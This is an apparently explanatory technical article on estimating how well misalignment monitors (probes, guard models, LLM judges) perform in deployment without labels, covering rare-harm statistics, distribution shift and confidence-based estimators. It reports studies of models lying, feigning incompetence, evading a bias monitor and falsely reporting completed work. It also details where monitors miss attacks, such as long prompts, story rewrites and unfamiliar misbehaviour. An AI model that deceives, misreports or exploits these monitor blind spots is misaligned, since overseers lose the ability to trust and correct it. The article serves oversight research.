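# Estimating a misalignment detector's accuracy in deployment without labels

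## What is being estimated, and why are labels missing?

A misalignment detector, or monitor, is a classifier that scores what an AI model writes or computes and flags whatever looks deceptive, harmful or sabotaging. Before deployment, developers measure a detector on labelled examples (the validation data), where someone has already determined which items are harmful. In deployment it scores new items, nearly all of which are never labelled. Several methods are meant to estimate the detector's performance from this unlabelled traffic, using its confidence, its agreement with other monitors, or drift in its scores. Judging these methods first requires defining exactly what they should estimate, because accuracy, the obvious choice, is nearly useless.

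### Scores and thresholds

The detector that needs the least computation is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, whereas having a second language model of similar ability read every exchange could double the total. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Google's Gemini.

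A guard model takes more compute. It is a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) on safe and unsafe conversations to output the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Developers can also skip this training and prompt a strong language model to judge the transcript. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, used GPT-5.5 Pro this way. The judge read each transcript together with the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and rated, from 0 to 10, its confidence that the model had lied.

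Each of these detectors produces a score, and a threshold determines which scores raise an alarm. Cooney and colleagues chose their threshold by hand, counting a grade of 8 or more as a lie. More often, developers choose the threshold based on the rate of false alarms they will accept. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that only 1% of a set of safe conversations scored above it, then counted how many unsafe conversations did.

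The false-alarm rate that developers can tolerate depends on who has to read the alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) states that review capacity fixes this rate, and describes an earlier set-up in which human reviewers could look at only 2% of an AI agent's runs. Some detectors cannot meet such a low limit. If a judge grades transcripts in whole numbers from 0 to 10 and gives the top grade to 3% of harmless ones, every threshold that flags anything has a false-alarm rate of at least 3%.

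### A million transcripts

Suppose a detector scores 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. The prevalence, or share of transcripts that are harmful, is then 0.01%. Suppose the detector flags 80% of the harmful transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones. Its recall is then 80%, its miss rate is 20%, and its false-alarm rate is 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
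| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, here 80 out of 10,079, or 0.8%. Reviewers open about 126 flagged transcripts for each harmful one they find. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 98.998%.

Now let the detector break so badly that it catches nothing harmful at all, while its false-alarm rate stays where it was. Accuracy falls to 98.990%. The reason is plain once accuracy is written out:

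accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

At a prevalence of 0.0001, raising recall from zero to 100% changes accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A drop in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.992% would cancel the effect of the collapse in recall on accuracy. A detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.99%, which is higher than the working detector's. The number of alarms wouldn't reveal the failure either. In a batch of a million, it falls from 10,079 to 9,999, and chance alone typically changes the number of false alarms by about a hundred from one batch to the next.

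Precision has a different defect in that it depends on prevalence. The same detector has a precision of 98.8%, instead of 0.8%, on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* objects to precision-based benchmark scores for this reason, since benchmark makers set prevalence far above its level in deployment.

Medical screening has the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, warns that the majority class dominates accuracy, and that even balanced accuracy can make a system look better than it is. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of harmless items that the system correctly leaves unflagged. The detector above has a balanced accuracy of 89.5%, even though 99 in 100 of its alarms are false.

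"Accuracy in deployment" has to mean two numbers, recall and the false-alarm rate. When misalignment is as rare as it realistically is, overall accuracy depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, so an estimate of overall accuracy alone gives almost no information about how often the detector misses misalignment.

### What a good AUROC leaves open

Papers on detectors mostly report a different figure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold or on prevalence. However, it does not measure calibration, meaning whether, for example, nine in ten of the verdicts a detector gives with confidence 0.9 are right. Squaring every probability a calibrated detector outputs would ruin its calibration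 but leave its AUROC unchanged.

A high AUROC can be misleading when someone has to pick a threshold. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. False-alarm rates below 1% take up only one hundredth of the plot's width, so a detector could catch nothing at those rates and still reach an AUROC of 0.99.

Real detectors come close to this. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, had AI agents carry out everyday chores in simulated apps, under pressures that made an honest report awkward, and trained a probe to catch reports containing false claims. They tested the probe on 37 runs with such a claim and 295 without, and it had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 1% of neutral turns raised an alarm, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all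 of them. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the counts are small and recall is measured per run while false alarms are measured per turn. But recall climbs so steeply that the probe could be excellent or nearly worthless depending on a few percentage points of reviewing budget.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports something similar for a monitor that combined activations with signals observable from outside the model. On one dataset, its AUROC was 0.957 and it caught 64% of positives with false alarms limited to 5%. On a second dataset, its AUROC was lower (0.935) but it caught 72% of positives under the same limit, so AUROC did not predict which dataset gave the better alarm system.

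Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Cooney and colleagues replicated a well-known deception probe from 2025, which had a reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and with that corrected, recall was 73.2%. AUROC could not have revealed the error because it doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen.

### Why validation figures do not carry over

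Deployment traffic seldom looks like the validation data, either because the inputs differ or because harm becomes more or less common. Detectors perform poorly under these changes, so developers can't rely on a recall and false-alarm rate measured once on the validation data.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples of models lying or telling the truth in 12 settings, including flattering a user's mistaken opinion and feigning incompetence. Fine-tuning models from Google's Gemma 3 family on half of the lie types raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types, AUROC stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same models did with a plain prompt, and longer training did not close the gap. The training transferred only between lie types that were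 superficially similar. Training on one kind of feigned inability helped with another (deliberately bad chess), but training on factual lies did not help with lies told in a role.

The result does not show that every detector fails, since a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 on these lies without fine-tuning. But a validation report would have included a number like the 0.95, which measured performance only on lies the detector had already seen.

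Kramár and colleagues found that a change as ordinary as longer prompts can make a probe miss most attacks. They chose each probe's threshold on short validation prompts, then tested it on cyberattack requests buried in very long stretches of computer code. The simplest design, which averages a linear score over every token (a word or piece of a word), missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, because the many harmless tokens in a long prompt diluted the attack's effect on the average. Its false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts was 0.5%, so the alarms would not have revealed the problem.

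A redesigned probe that takes the highest score over short windows of text missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, even though it was also trained only on short prompts. The same probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that robustness to distribution shift remains a difficult problem for both probes and language-model classifiers. They were able to fix the long-prompt failure only because they had built a labelled set of long attacks and could see the 99.1% miss rate. A developer who knows which change is coming can prepare for it and has little need for an estimate.

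To imitate unforeseen failures, Feng and colleagues trained guard models on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from it. With the threshold set at a 1% false-alarm rate, a guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind and, on average, 38.8% of the unfamiliar ones. It caught 82.7% of conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user, 0.6% of those in which the assistant lied about missing or failed software tools, and none of those with insecure code. Every tool call in the training data had succeeded and was labelled "safe", and the guard model seems to have learned to classify tool calls as safe.

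Commercial guard models train on many more kinds of failure, so 38.8% is probably too pessimistic for them. Feng and colleagues measured how much variety helps by training on six of the unfamiliar kinds and testing on the seventh. The broader training clearly helped with some kinds, such as hidden tool use and scheming. For most, it helped little more than a collection of separate guard models did, each trained on one extra kind.

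Cooney and colleagues evaluated deception probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities, using models prompted to lie and models that had learned to lie through fine-tuning. Median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 for the prompted models but between 0.50 and 0.65 for the fine-tuned ones (chance is 0.50). Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found that the signal a probe picks up is unstable across tasks, and that the best probing method often changes with the dataset. Validation accuracy therefore depends on the dataset as well as the detector, and in deployment the dataset is new.

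### Why nobody has the labels

The direct solution is to label some deployment traffic and measure accuracy again. One obstacle is that harm is rare. After several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more. A first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. Because it targeted one kind of event, it doesn't measure how common misbehaviour is in general, but it does illustrate how many transcripts a search may have to cover to find a few harmful ones.

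Because harmful transcripts are rare, finding a detector's misses takes far more review than counting its false alarms. In the million-transcript deployment, reviewers who read all 10,079 flagged transcripts will learn the precision and the number of false alarms. The 20 misses are among the 989,921 transcripts that nobody has a reason to open, about one in every 49,500. Someone who read a thousand of those at random would have a 98% chance of finding nothing harmful. Ordinary review therefore leaves recall unknown unless developers plant test attacks of their own.

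The other obstacle is that a reviewer may read a transcript and still be unable to tell whether it shows deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Applying that label means making a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, and they describe three ways that claim can go wrong.

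A behaviour can mislead without any strategy behind it, as when a stick insect fools birds. Smith and colleagues compare this to a language model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It is impossible to tell from the summaries alone whether the model was hiding something or had only acquired a reflex for harsher adjectives. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely, given how narrow the training was. Settling the question would take experiments that vary what the model has reason to believe and test whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

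Roleplay also makes it harder to label a response as a lie. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. There may have been a breach, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and included stage directions describing its rigid posture and steady voice. This is a lie under MASK's rules, but it reads much more like fiction, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't deceiving anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher.

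A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case an apparent lie is sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. A labeller who takes what Gemini usually says about itself as its real belief will mark "I am Qwen" as deception. But the model was very hard to argue out of its new identity, which was not the case when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". The researchers conclude that the original prompt had changed the model's belief. The difference between the two prompts counts against the other explanation they consider, that Gemini was merely obeying the system prompt.

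The same doubts apply to the validation data. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled their examples with simple rules, such as whether an answer changed under pressure, and then had GPT-5 re-examine the candidates with full information. About a quarter of the labels changed, and the researchers write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

Experimenters can label lies by fine-tuning a model to hold a secret belief and deny it, but the labels are correct only if the model actually holds that belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One, trained to think that its user was female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time. For their own models, they kept only the answers in which the chain of thought stated the hidden belief. This is an improvement,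 but they point out that it is circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. The test set therefore includes only lies that somebody can already detect in at least one setting, and the lies that matter most in deployment may be ones that nobody can yet detect in any setting.

For some purposes, we can label deception without knowing what the agent believes. Zhang and colleagues label a report deceptive when it materially misleads the user, judged against the log of what the agent saw and did, and they make no claim about intent. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Their automated judge reached no decisive verdict on 1% to 15% of runs, depending on the model. The method also requires a record that contradicts the report,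 so it would miss an agent that deliberately does its work slightly badly and truthfully reports what it did.

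## Can accuracy be identified without labels?

Developers without deployment labels still have labelled validation data and unlabelled deployment traffic. The detector's current accuracy is identifiable, in the statistical sense, if only one value would fit unlimited data of both kinds. If it isn't identifiable, collecting more traffic won't determine it, and every estimate rests on an assumption that developers can't test with that traffic.

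### The impossibility result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that accuracy in deployment is not identifiable in general, even given the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels in validation and the exact distribution of inputs in deployment. Without further assumptions, it is identifiable if and only if the probability of each label given each input in deployment is identifiable. For a misalignment detector, that means the probability that each transcript in the traffic is harmful.

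One direction of the proof is simple. If we know the chance that each transcript is harmful, we know the chance that each verdict is wrong, and averaging those chances over the traffic gives the error rate.

Conversely, suppose that two accounts of the deployment, A and B, both fit all the data but give different chances of harm for some transcripts. A detector could clear every transcript for which the chance is higher under A than under B, and flag every transcript for which it is lower. On these transcripts, the detector would be wrong more often if A is true than if B is true. It therefore has two possible error rates, and no amount of unlabelled traffic can show which is correct.

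This condition is demanding, because anyone who knew the chance of harm for every transcript could build the most accurate possible detector by flagging those above one half. Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying accuracy is, in general, as hard as identifying the best possible classifier.

The proof relies on a detector chosen to suit the disagreement. Identifying the accuracy of one particular detector requires less information. Accuracy, recall and the false-alarm rate all follow from the flag rate, the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, and the share of unflagged transcripts that are harmful. Developers get the first two from ordinary review, but the third could be anything unless they add an assumption.

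Estimating prevalence or calibration instead of accuracy doesn't avoid the problem. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proved that calibrating a classifier on new data, estimating prevalence in that data, and predicting the classifier's accuracy on it are equivalent tasks. A perfect method for any one of them would solve the other two. For instance, running a perfect accuracy predictor separately on the flagged and unflagged transcripts would give the number of harmful transcripts in each group, and so the prevalence. Applying a perfect prevalence estimator only to transcripts that score 0.9 would give the fraction of them that are harmful, which is the calibrated value of that score.

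### Covariate shift and label shift

The impossibility result implies that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Each method assumes that something stays fixed between validation and deployment, and the two most common assumptions fix different things. Below, *x* is the input and *y* is its label.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but P(*y* | *x*) does not, so a given transcript is as likely to be harmful as it was in validation. Under label shift, the prevalence P(*y*) changes but P(*x* | *y*) does not, so harmful and harmless transcripts each look as they did in validation.

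Moreo links the choice between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift to the direction of causation. Covariate shift is typical of problems where the input causes the label, and label shift is typical of problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Misalignment detection includes both kinds of problem. Whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack depends on the prompt's contents, which suggests covariate shift. If a model's intention to deceive produces the transcript, label shift is the more natural assumption.

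Neither assumption has to hold. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) also lists concept shift, in which the inputs can look exactly as they did while their labels change. For example, a detector might read only an agent's closing reports. If the agent used to write "all done" when it had finished and now writes it when it has not, the reports will look the same even though more of them are lies.

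Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated such a change on 590,540 card transactions by relabelling a growing share of the fraud as legitimate while leaving the inputs alone. The fraud model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.162 to 0.008 over five monthly windows. A monitoring score built from label-free signals was the same in every window as it would have been without the relabelling. When Solozobov disturbed the inputs instead, the monitoring score changed in all five windows. The signals depended only on inputs and model outputs, so relabelling could not have changed the monitoring score. The experiment therefore illustrates the theorem but adds no independent evidence for it.

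### One set of data, two answers

The corollary applies even when developers know that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift but don't know which. Suppose half the validation items are harmful, and a detector raises an alarm when an item scores high. In validation, 60% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones score high, so 35% of all items score high and the error rate is 25%. In deployment, only 15% score high.

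If the change is a covariate shift in the score, the share of harmful items at each score is the same as in validation. That share was 85.7% for high-scoring items (30 out of every 35) and 30.8% for low-scoring items (20 out of every 65). Applying these shares to the new mix of scores gives a prevalence of 39.0%.

If the change is a label shift, 60% of harmful items and 10% of harmless items still score high. The prevalence must then satisfy 0.15 = 0.6 × prevalence + 0.1 × (1 − prevalence), which makes it 10%. Here are both answers for 10,000 deployment items:

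| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| High score, harmful | 1,286 | 600 |
| High score, harmless | 214 | 900 |
| Low score, harmful | 2,615 | 400 |
| Low score, harmless | 5,885 | 8,100 |
| Prevalence | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Error rate | 28.3% | 13.0% |
| Recall | 33% | 60% |

The same traffic, with 1,500 high scores and 8,500 low ones, could mean that the detector has become slightly worse than it was in validation or much better, and that its recall has nearly halved or stayed the same. Without any assumptions, the range is wider still. The error rate could be zero, if every high-scoring item is harmful and every low-scoring item is harmless, or 100%, if the reverse is true.

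According to *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models* (2014), a calculation based on covariate shift underestimates the change in prevalence when the real change is label shift. In the example, the estimated prevalence falls from 50% to 39%, but the true prevalence falls to 10%. The error shrinks as the classifier separates the classes better.

Garg and colleagues make the same argument with two bell curves of equal width, one for each class. Their claim that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier is too strong, because their derivation has a sign error. The error rates are equal when the validation set is balanced and the threshold is midway between the curves. Recall still differs in that case, and the corollary requires only one classifier with two possible error rates.

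Tasche shows that covariate shift can hold for the full inputs but fail for a score computed from them. Suppose two kinds of transcript both score low, and 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second are harmful. If validation contains equal numbers of each, 30% of its low-scoring transcripts are harmful. If the first kind makes up 90% of low-scoring transcripts in deployment, the harmful share falls to 14%, even though each transcript is as likely to be harmful as before. By contrast, if label shift holds for the transcripts, it also holds for any score computed from them.

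Covariate shift also helps only where validation contained inputs like the new ones. The usual correction weights each validation item by how much more common such items are in deployment, so it can't account for kinds of input that never appeared in validation. Neither assumption is usable for the long prompts on which the simplest probe of Kramár and colleagues failed. Covariate shift may well hold, because a cyberattack request is still a cyberattack request inside a long file of code, but the validation prompts were all short. Label shift does not hold, because the harmful prompts no longer looked like those in validation.

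How well practical methods work also depends on the kind of shift. In Moreo's experiments, LasCal, a calibration method designed for label shift, did much better than the other established methods when only the prevalence changed. It tended to do poorly under covariate shift, when Moreo trained classifiers on reviews of businesses and applied them to film reviews.

Researchers have looked for weaker assumptions that cover both kinds of change. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lets the labels and a few input features change together, provided that the distribution of the remaining features given those features and the labels stays the same. If every feature may change, accuracy is again not identifiable.

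*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific result for recall. It studies how to set a separate threshold for each class so that a classifier is reliable on all of them. For a misalignment detector, developers might want a threshold that catches 90% of harmful transcripts, even after a new cluster of low-scoring transcripts appears in the traffic. The old threshold still works if the cluster is harmless, but it may have to drop far enough to flag the cluster if it is harmful. The unlabeled data are the same in both cases, so any label-free rule that guarantees 90% recall in both must raise needless alarms when the cluster is harmless. More traffic would give a more precise estimate of the cluster's size but would not show whether it is harmful. Han and colleagues stress that this holds for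 unrestricted shifts, and that assuming covariate or label shift can restore a guarantee.

### One equation, three unknowns

What a single detector reveals about itself in deployment fits into one equation:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Developers observe the left-hand side of the equation but don't know any of the three quantities on the right. Epidemiologists use the same equation for an imperfect medical test. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) note in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that it has three parameters and only one piece of information to fit them.

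The detector with a million transcripts flagged 10,079 of them, a flag rate of 1.0079%. Very different detectors would produce that number:

| Prevalence | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful transcripts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010% | 80% | 1.000% | 20 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 1.008% | 100 |
| 0.113% | 8% | 1.000% | about 1,040 |

Between the top two rows, recall falls to zero, but a change of 0.008 percentage points in the false-alarm rate hides the loss. In the bottom row, the false-alarm rate is unchanged and recall falls to a tenth of its former value, but an elevenfold rise in prevalence offsets the drop.

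Under label shift, recall and the false-alarm rate keep their validation values, and the equation can be solved for prevalence:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It is useful for estimating how common a disease is, but using it to check whether a detector still works is circular, because it assumes that the recall measured in validation still holds. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, say that the test's error rates must be "transportable" to the new population.

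When harm is rare, the formula is also very sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. With the correct recall of 80% and false-alarm rate of 1%, it returns the true prevalence of 0.01%. If validation had put the false-alarm rate at 0.9%, the estimate would be 0.136%, almost fourteen times the true value. At 1.1%, the estimate would be negative, so developers would at least know that the validation figures cannot be right for this traffic.

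Edwards and colleagues describe an East African health study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty came from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

### What each family of estimators assumes

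An estimator needs information that is not in the traffic to get a unique answer. Methods based on the detector's confidence assume that a given confidence corresponds to the same chance of being correct as it did in validation. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which predicts accuracy as the share of items above a fitted confidence threshold, assumes only that the threshold still works in deployment, but Garg and colleagues, who proposed it, write that it must also fail on some shifts. Methods based on agreement run several monitors on the same items. This gives more equations than a single flag rate does, and they can be solved if the monitors' errors are independent given the true label. Methods based on the distribution of scores assume label shift, or at least that the distribution of scores within each class is the same as in validation. Any of these assumptions can fail by accident,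 and a strategic model might violate them deliberately.

| Basis of the estimate | Added assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's confidence | Calibration survives the shift | The detector confidently clears a new kind of harmful transcript |
| Agreement between monitors | Conditional independence of their errors, given the true label | Monitors trained on the same data miss the same transcripts |
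| The distribution of scores | Stable class-conditional scores: harmful and harmless items each score as they did in validation | Long prompts lower the scores of harmful requests |

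## Can a detector's confidence predict its accuracy?

When a detector outputs a probability of harm, each verdict has a confidence, which is the detector's estimate of the chance that the verdict is right. If a transcript scores 0.9 and is flagged, the verdict's confidence is 0.9. If it scores 0.2 and is cleared, the confidence is 0.8. Average confidence, difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence (ATC) are three methods for estimating accuracy in deployment from these confidences.

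### Three estimates from ten items

Average confidence takes the numbers at face value:

estimated accuracy = mean confidence in deployment

This is correct if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

Difference of confidences allows for a detector that is not calibrated. It starts from the accuracy measured in validation and subtracts the fall in mean confidence since then:

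estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (mean validation confidence − mean deployment confidence)

This assumes that a detector whose confidence was five points too high in validation is still exactly five points too confident in deployment.

ATC uses confidence only to rank verdicts. It first finds a threshold *t* on the validation data such that

share of validation items with confidence below *t* = validation error rate

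and then applies the same threshold to the traffic:

estimated accuracy = share of deployment items with confidence of at least *t*

Suppose a detector gave these confidences, and that two of its ten validation verdicts were wrong:

| | Confidences | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.867 |
| Deployment | 0.99, 0.99, 0.96, 0.92, 0.88, 0.78, 0.74, 0.72, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.818 |

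Average confidence gives an estimate of 81.8%. Mean confidence is 4.9 points lower than on validation, so difference of confidences gives 80% − 4.9% = 75.1%. ATC requires a threshold with two validation items below it, such as 0.75. Six of the ten deployment items are above 0.75, so the estimate is 60%.

Ten items are too few for ATC in particular. Any threshold between 0.70 and 0.80 fits the validation data equally well, and the estimate can range from 50% to 80% depending on which one is chosen. Thousands of validation items would narrow that range to almost nothing, but they wouldn't make the three methods agree, because each assumes something different about the shift.

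The ATC threshold doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. It would still be 0.75 if the two validation errors were the verdicts with confidence 0.99 and 0.98, since the method uses only the number of errors. What has to hold becomes clear if we write out the difference between the estimated and the true error rate:

estimated error − true error = share of verdicts that are right but below *t* − share that are wrong but above *t*

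ATC sets its confidence threshold so that, in validation, mistakes above the threshold are as common as correct verdicts below it. Its accuracy estimate is correct in deployment if the two remain equally common. Garg and colleagues analyse a toy classifier that uses one reliable feature and one that is only correlated with the label. For this classifier, ATC stays exact however much that correlation changes. But if the reliable feature covers a narrower range of values in deployment, ATC can overestimate accuracy, because there are fewer correct verdicts below the threshold to offset the mistakes above it.

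All three estimates fail when a detector confidently clears a kind of harm. Suppose the deployment items above also included ten harmful transcripts, each cleared with confidence 0.99. Average confidence would rise from 81.8% to 90.4%, difference of confidences from 75.1% to 83.7%, and ATC from 60% to 80%, even though at least half of the twenty verdicts would be wrong.

### Results on image and text benchmarks

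Garg and colleagues introduced ATC in 2022, and it clearly improved on earlier methods. They trained classifiers on standard image and text datasets, estimated each classifier's accuracy on shifted versions of those datasets, and compared the estimates with the true accuracy. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for classifiers recalibrated on validation data.

| Test data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
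|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Toxicity in online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

The toxicity classifier is the closest to a safety detector, and ATC's estimate of its accuracy was off by about seven points. The last two rows matter more for misalignment because the classes stayed the same but their members changed, as when a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds and then has to recognise others. A new form of sabotage is likewise a new subgroup of "harmful". ATC was still the best of the methods tested, but its estimates were off by 11 to 18 points, which is too inaccurate for developers to judge whether a detector is still usable.

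Garg and colleagues tested ATC with two measures of confidence, the highest class probability and negative entropy, which is higher when a classifier spreads its probability less evenly over the classes. The choice makes no difference for a detector with two classes. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that ATC depends only on how the measure ranks the items, and that nearly all the common measures rank them identically when there are two classes.

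Any recalibration that preserves the ranking therefore leaves the ATC estimate unchanged. Developers can use ATC with a badly calibrated detector, but if the estimate is wrong, uniformly lowering the detector's confidence will not fix it. A recalibration that treats flagged and cleared items differently can change the ranking, and so the estimate.

Researchers had mostly used average confidence as a baseline. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, proved that it is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the classifier is calibrated on the deployment data, and that it converges to the true accuracy as the number of items grows. In their experiments with synthetic covariate shift, it often beat more complex estimators, including some that had beaten it in earlier papers. The best estimator depended heavily on the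 case, and in many cases an estimator's error rose in proportion to the classifier's calibration error.

They also point out that earlier papers tested estimators on whole datasets of thousands or tens of thousands of items, whereas someone monitoring a deployed system often needs an estimate from only a few hundred. An estimator that is right on average over large datasets may vary too much between small batches to be useful.

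### Estimating recall from confidence

Accuracy is the wrong target for a detector of rare harm, and all three estimators predict only accuracy. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, extended average confidence to recall, precision and any other measure that can be computed from the counts of right and wrong verdicts of each kind. They call the method confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). If the scores are calibrated, each one is the probability that its transcript is harmful, and adding them up gives expected counts:

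expected harmful items caught = sum of the scores of flagged items

expected harmful items missed = sum of the scores of unflagged items

Estimated recall is the sum of the flagged items' scores divided by the sum of all items' scores. Suppose the detector in the ten-item example flagged the deployment items with confidences 0.96, 0.88 and 0.74 and cleared the other seven. A flagged item's score is its confidence, so the flagged scores add up to 2.58. Each cleared item's score is one minus its confidence, and these add up to 1.40. Estimated recall is 2.58 / 3.98, or about 65%. A similar calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 7%. Estimated accuracy is still 81.8%, the same as average confidence.

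CBPE also gives a confidence interval, by assuming that each verdict has a probability of being correct that is set by its score. The interval accounts for chance variation in how many verdicts are correct, but not for the possibility that those probabilities are wrong.

That possibility is serious when harm is rare. In the deployment of a million transcripts, the detector caught 80 harmful transcripts and left 20 among the 989,921 it didn't flag. For CBPE to estimate recall correctly at 80%, the scores of the unflagged transcripts would have to average 0.002%. If they averaged 0.012%, just one hundredth of a percentage point higher, CBPE would estimate about 119 misses and a recall of 40%, half the correct figure. If every unflagged transcript scored zero, meaning the detector was completely confident it was safe, CBPE would estimate no misses and a recall of 100%.

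*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) also finds that confidence-based estimates work poorly on imbalanced data. A neural network's confidence is biased differently for rare classes than for common ones, so a single correction fitted to all the data leaves large errors on the rare classes. The paper, which mainly studies medical images, fits separate calibration parameters for each class. This should help with a bias already present in validation, but fitting the parameters requires labelled examples of the rare classes, which may be scarce.

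Another improvement is to recalibrate the detector for the new traffic. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) weights the validation items to resemble deployment, recalibrates the scores on the weighted items, and then applies CBPE. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025), a presentation of the work, reports that this method gave the best estimates of accuracy, F1 and AUROC of the methods tested, across more than 900 combinations of dataset and model built from US census data. Like other corrections for covariate shift, it has no guarantee when the covariate shift assumption fails or when deployment contains inputs unlike any in validation, which could easily happen with a new kind of misbehaviour.

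Solozobov argues that CBPE is circular because it depends on calibration, which tends to deteriorate when the relation between inputs and labels changes. Its estimates then typically come out too high, at a time when developers most need them to be correct.

### Using a probe to check the verdicts

A detector's internal activations may contain better evidence than its score about whether a verdict is right. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026), the most direct study of confidence-based estimation on safety classifiers, trained probes on the classifiers' activations to predict whether each verdict was correct.

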